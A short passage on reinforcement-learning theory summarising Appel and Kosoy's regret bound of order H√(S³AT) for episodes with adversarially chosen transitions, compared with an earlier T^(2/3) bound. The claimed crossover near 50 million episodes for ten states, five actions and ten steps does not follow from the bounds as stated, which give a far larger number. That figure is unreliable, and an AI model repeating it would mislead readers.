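The framework also improves known upper bounds. Appel and Kosoy consider episodes with S states, A actions and H steps, in which nature may choose each transition from a set. They obtain regret of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, whereas an earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states, five actions, ten steps and rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one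 can achieve a √T rate.
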